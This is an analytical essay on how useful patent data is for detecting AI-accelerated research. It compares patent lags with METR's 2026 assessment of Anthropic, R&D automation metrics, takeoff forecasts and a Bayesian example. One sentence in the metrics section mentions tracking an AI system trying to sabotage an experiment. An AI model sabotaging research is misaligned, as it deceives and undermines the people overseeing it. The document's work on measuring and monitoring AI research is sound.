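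Patent offices could improve these figures without revealing anyone's invention. They have to sort new applications by technology to find the right examiners. The USPTO says it focused its hiring of 800 examiners in fiscal 2025 on areas with large backlogs and high filing rates, so it must already track filings by area. If offices released monthly totals for each field, along with the number of separate applicants, analysts could start to compare fields within a month or two of filing. Offices would have to combine very small fields, because a sudden rise in one might reveal what a single company was working on.

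These early figures would still not measure quality. They would be most useful for deciding which fields to examine closely when the documents come out.

### The 9% fall in American applications

Filing totals can also show that a headline is misleading. IFI CLAIMS announced in a press release of 13 January, *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026), that US applications had fallen by 9% in 2025 to their lowest level since 2019. The patent office's own figures looked quite different, and Crouch (2025), in *The Surprising Headline of 2025*, found that the office issued almost exactly as many ordinary patents in 2025 as in 2024.

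| What the figure counts | Period | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| US applications, IFI CLAIMS | Calendar year 2025 | −9% |
| New US applications, USPTO | October 2024 to September 2025 | +2.0% |
| US grants, IFI CLAIMS | Calendar year 2025 | −0.2% |
| US utility patents issued, Crouch | Calendar year 2025 | +0.1% |

The "applications" in IFI's press release are almost certainly those published in 2025, not those filed that year, though the release doesn't specify. IFI builds its database from public documents, and most applications filed in 2025 were still confidential on 13 January 2026. A count by filing date would have dropped by much more than 9%.

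IFI could have used the office's confidential totals instead, but this is very unlikely. Filings were up by 2.0% in the year to September, so they would have had to fall by roughly 40% in the last three months of 2025 for the calendar year to end 9% down. The government shutdown that autumn can't have caused such a drop, because the patent office used its reserves to stay fully open. In April 2026 its director said it had welcomed "more new applications".

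Applications published in 2025 mostly had priority dates between July 2023 and June 2024. Some of their US filing dates are later, because foreign companies often file at home first. The 9% fall therefore mainly reflects inventions from 2023 and early 2024, and some of it may be unrelated to invention. For example, a delay in preparing documents for publication would lower one year's count and raise the next. The published figures don't show why the count fell, but IFI's marketing manager, Lily Iacurci, wondered whether companies were relying more on trade secrets or still feeling the effects of COVID.

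In *Patent Applications Drop 9.0 Percent in 2025*, the economist Dean Baker linked the fall to the Trump administration's cuts to research funding and its stricter visa rules, and suggested the shutdown as another possible cause. He was struck to see an effect in the administration's first year because he had expected the damage to take much longer. But companies had first filed nearly all of the applications published in 2025 before Trump returned to office that January. Baker may be right about the long-term damage, but it could only begin to appear in patent data in the second half of 2026, when applications first filed under the new policies started to become public.

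A forecaster looking for a takeoff could make the same mistake in the other direction. If IFI reports in January 2027 that applications jumped in 2026, most of those applications will date from July 2024 to June 2025, so the forecaster could learn little from them about the AI systems companies are using when the report appears.

### Looking inside the AI companies

Researchers can also study automation while it is happening. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is automated and what follows from it. None of them uses patents. Several would pick up a change in how people work before it led to any invention:

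- **Researchers' time.** Software would record how researchers divide their days between tasks such as writing code and checking what AI has produced.
- **Use of computing power.** If AI does more of the research, a company should devote more of its computers to running AI systems for its own staff.
- **Capital share.** This is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. In an invented example, a company spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on salaries, a share of 60%. If it moves $2 billion from salaries to computing, the share rises to 80%.
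- **Comparative trials.** People working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI would all attempt the same research tasks.

If a company replaced half its engineers with AI and kept inventing at the same rate, its capital share would rise but its patent count would not. The metrics also cover safety problems that don't appear in patents, such as an AI system trying to sabotage an experiment.

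Most of the metrics require a company's cooperation, and several would reveal commercially sensitive information. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some metrics in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. They recommend that outsiders start with estimates of computing use and the number of researchers, which can draw on public sources. Individual metrics can also mislead. For example, the capital share also rises when chips become more expensive, even without any automation.

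From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's permission. METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys and internal data on model performance, computing and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

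METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up depends heavily on the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

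METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

METR published its findings on 5 November, a week after the work ended. If Anthropic had applied for patents on inventions from the last weeks of that work, the applications would become public around April 2028. AI developers also patent few of their training methods.

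Companies' safety decisions can depend on figures this recent. Anthropic has a safety threshold that is met when AI research progresses twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its findings show that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In a securities filing the same week, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Patent data on the same period would come about 18 months too late to inform that judgment.

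Outsiders can't check most of METR's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The assessment also covers only one company, which could refuse to take part next time. Anyone can download patent records and redo an analysis of them, even if the companies concerned dislike the result.

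The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions five days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the causes of a twofold speed-up multiply together and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's factor is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7.) In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

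They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group made several separate calculations:

| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in how much AI speeds up work, as reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
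| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

None of these methods uses patents. The group's previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), covered how long a coding task AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Data on all three are available within weeks or months.

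However, at least two of these methods use data from Anthropic, so an error in the company's figures could affect both. Patents could provide a check from outside the AI industry. They cover drugs, batteries and machine tools as well as software, so they are suited to showing whether a speed-up has spread to other industries, which a study of one AI company can't do. They also go back many decades, whereas METR's comparison begins in March 2024.

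But if the 2027 forecast is right, the superhuman AI researcher will arrive before anyone can read the battery company's first extra applications.

### How far a rise in patents should move a forecast

Bayes's rule gives a way to work out how much a forecast should change after new evidence. The probabilities in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has begun to accelerate research across the economy. If it has, there is an 80% chance that patent applications rise noticeably. If it hasn't, they might still rise because of cheaper drafting, government targets or one company's change of strategy, so the forecaster gives that a 50% chance. Patent applications then rise, and the new probability is

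$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.24}{0.59} \approx 41\%$$

The rise moves the forecast by only 11 percentage points because it was fairly likely either way. More specific evidence would move it further:

| What the forecaster learns | Probability if research is accelerating | Probability if it isn't | New forecast, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications rise | 0.8 | 0.5 | 41% |
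| Applications don't rise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Applications rise mainly in fields where AI can do much of the research | 0.6 | 0.15 | 63% |

A flat patent count looks like strong evidence against acceleration in the second row, but this assumes that companies keep patenting what they invent. If they might keep their best AI-assisted discoveries secret, the chance that patent counts rise under acceleration could be 60% instead of 80%. A flat count would then lower the forecast only to about 26%, and a rise would increase it only to 34%.

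The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A company that files more applications usually creates more patent families too, so when both rise, the second rise adds very little evidence. Applying the first row twice would take the forecast from 30% to 52%, which is too large an increase.

Delay also makes patent data less valuable because the forecaster will probably have learned about the same period from other sources by the time the data arrive. For example, a rise in published applications in March 2028 would be evidence about research in 2026. If other sources had already raised the forecast to 90%, the same rise in applications would increase it only to about 94%.

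The delay matters much less to someone who expects a slow takeoff. If AI research speeds up in 2026 but other industries take until the late 2030s to follow, published applications from 2028 and 2029 would still come early enough to show which industries had started to change.
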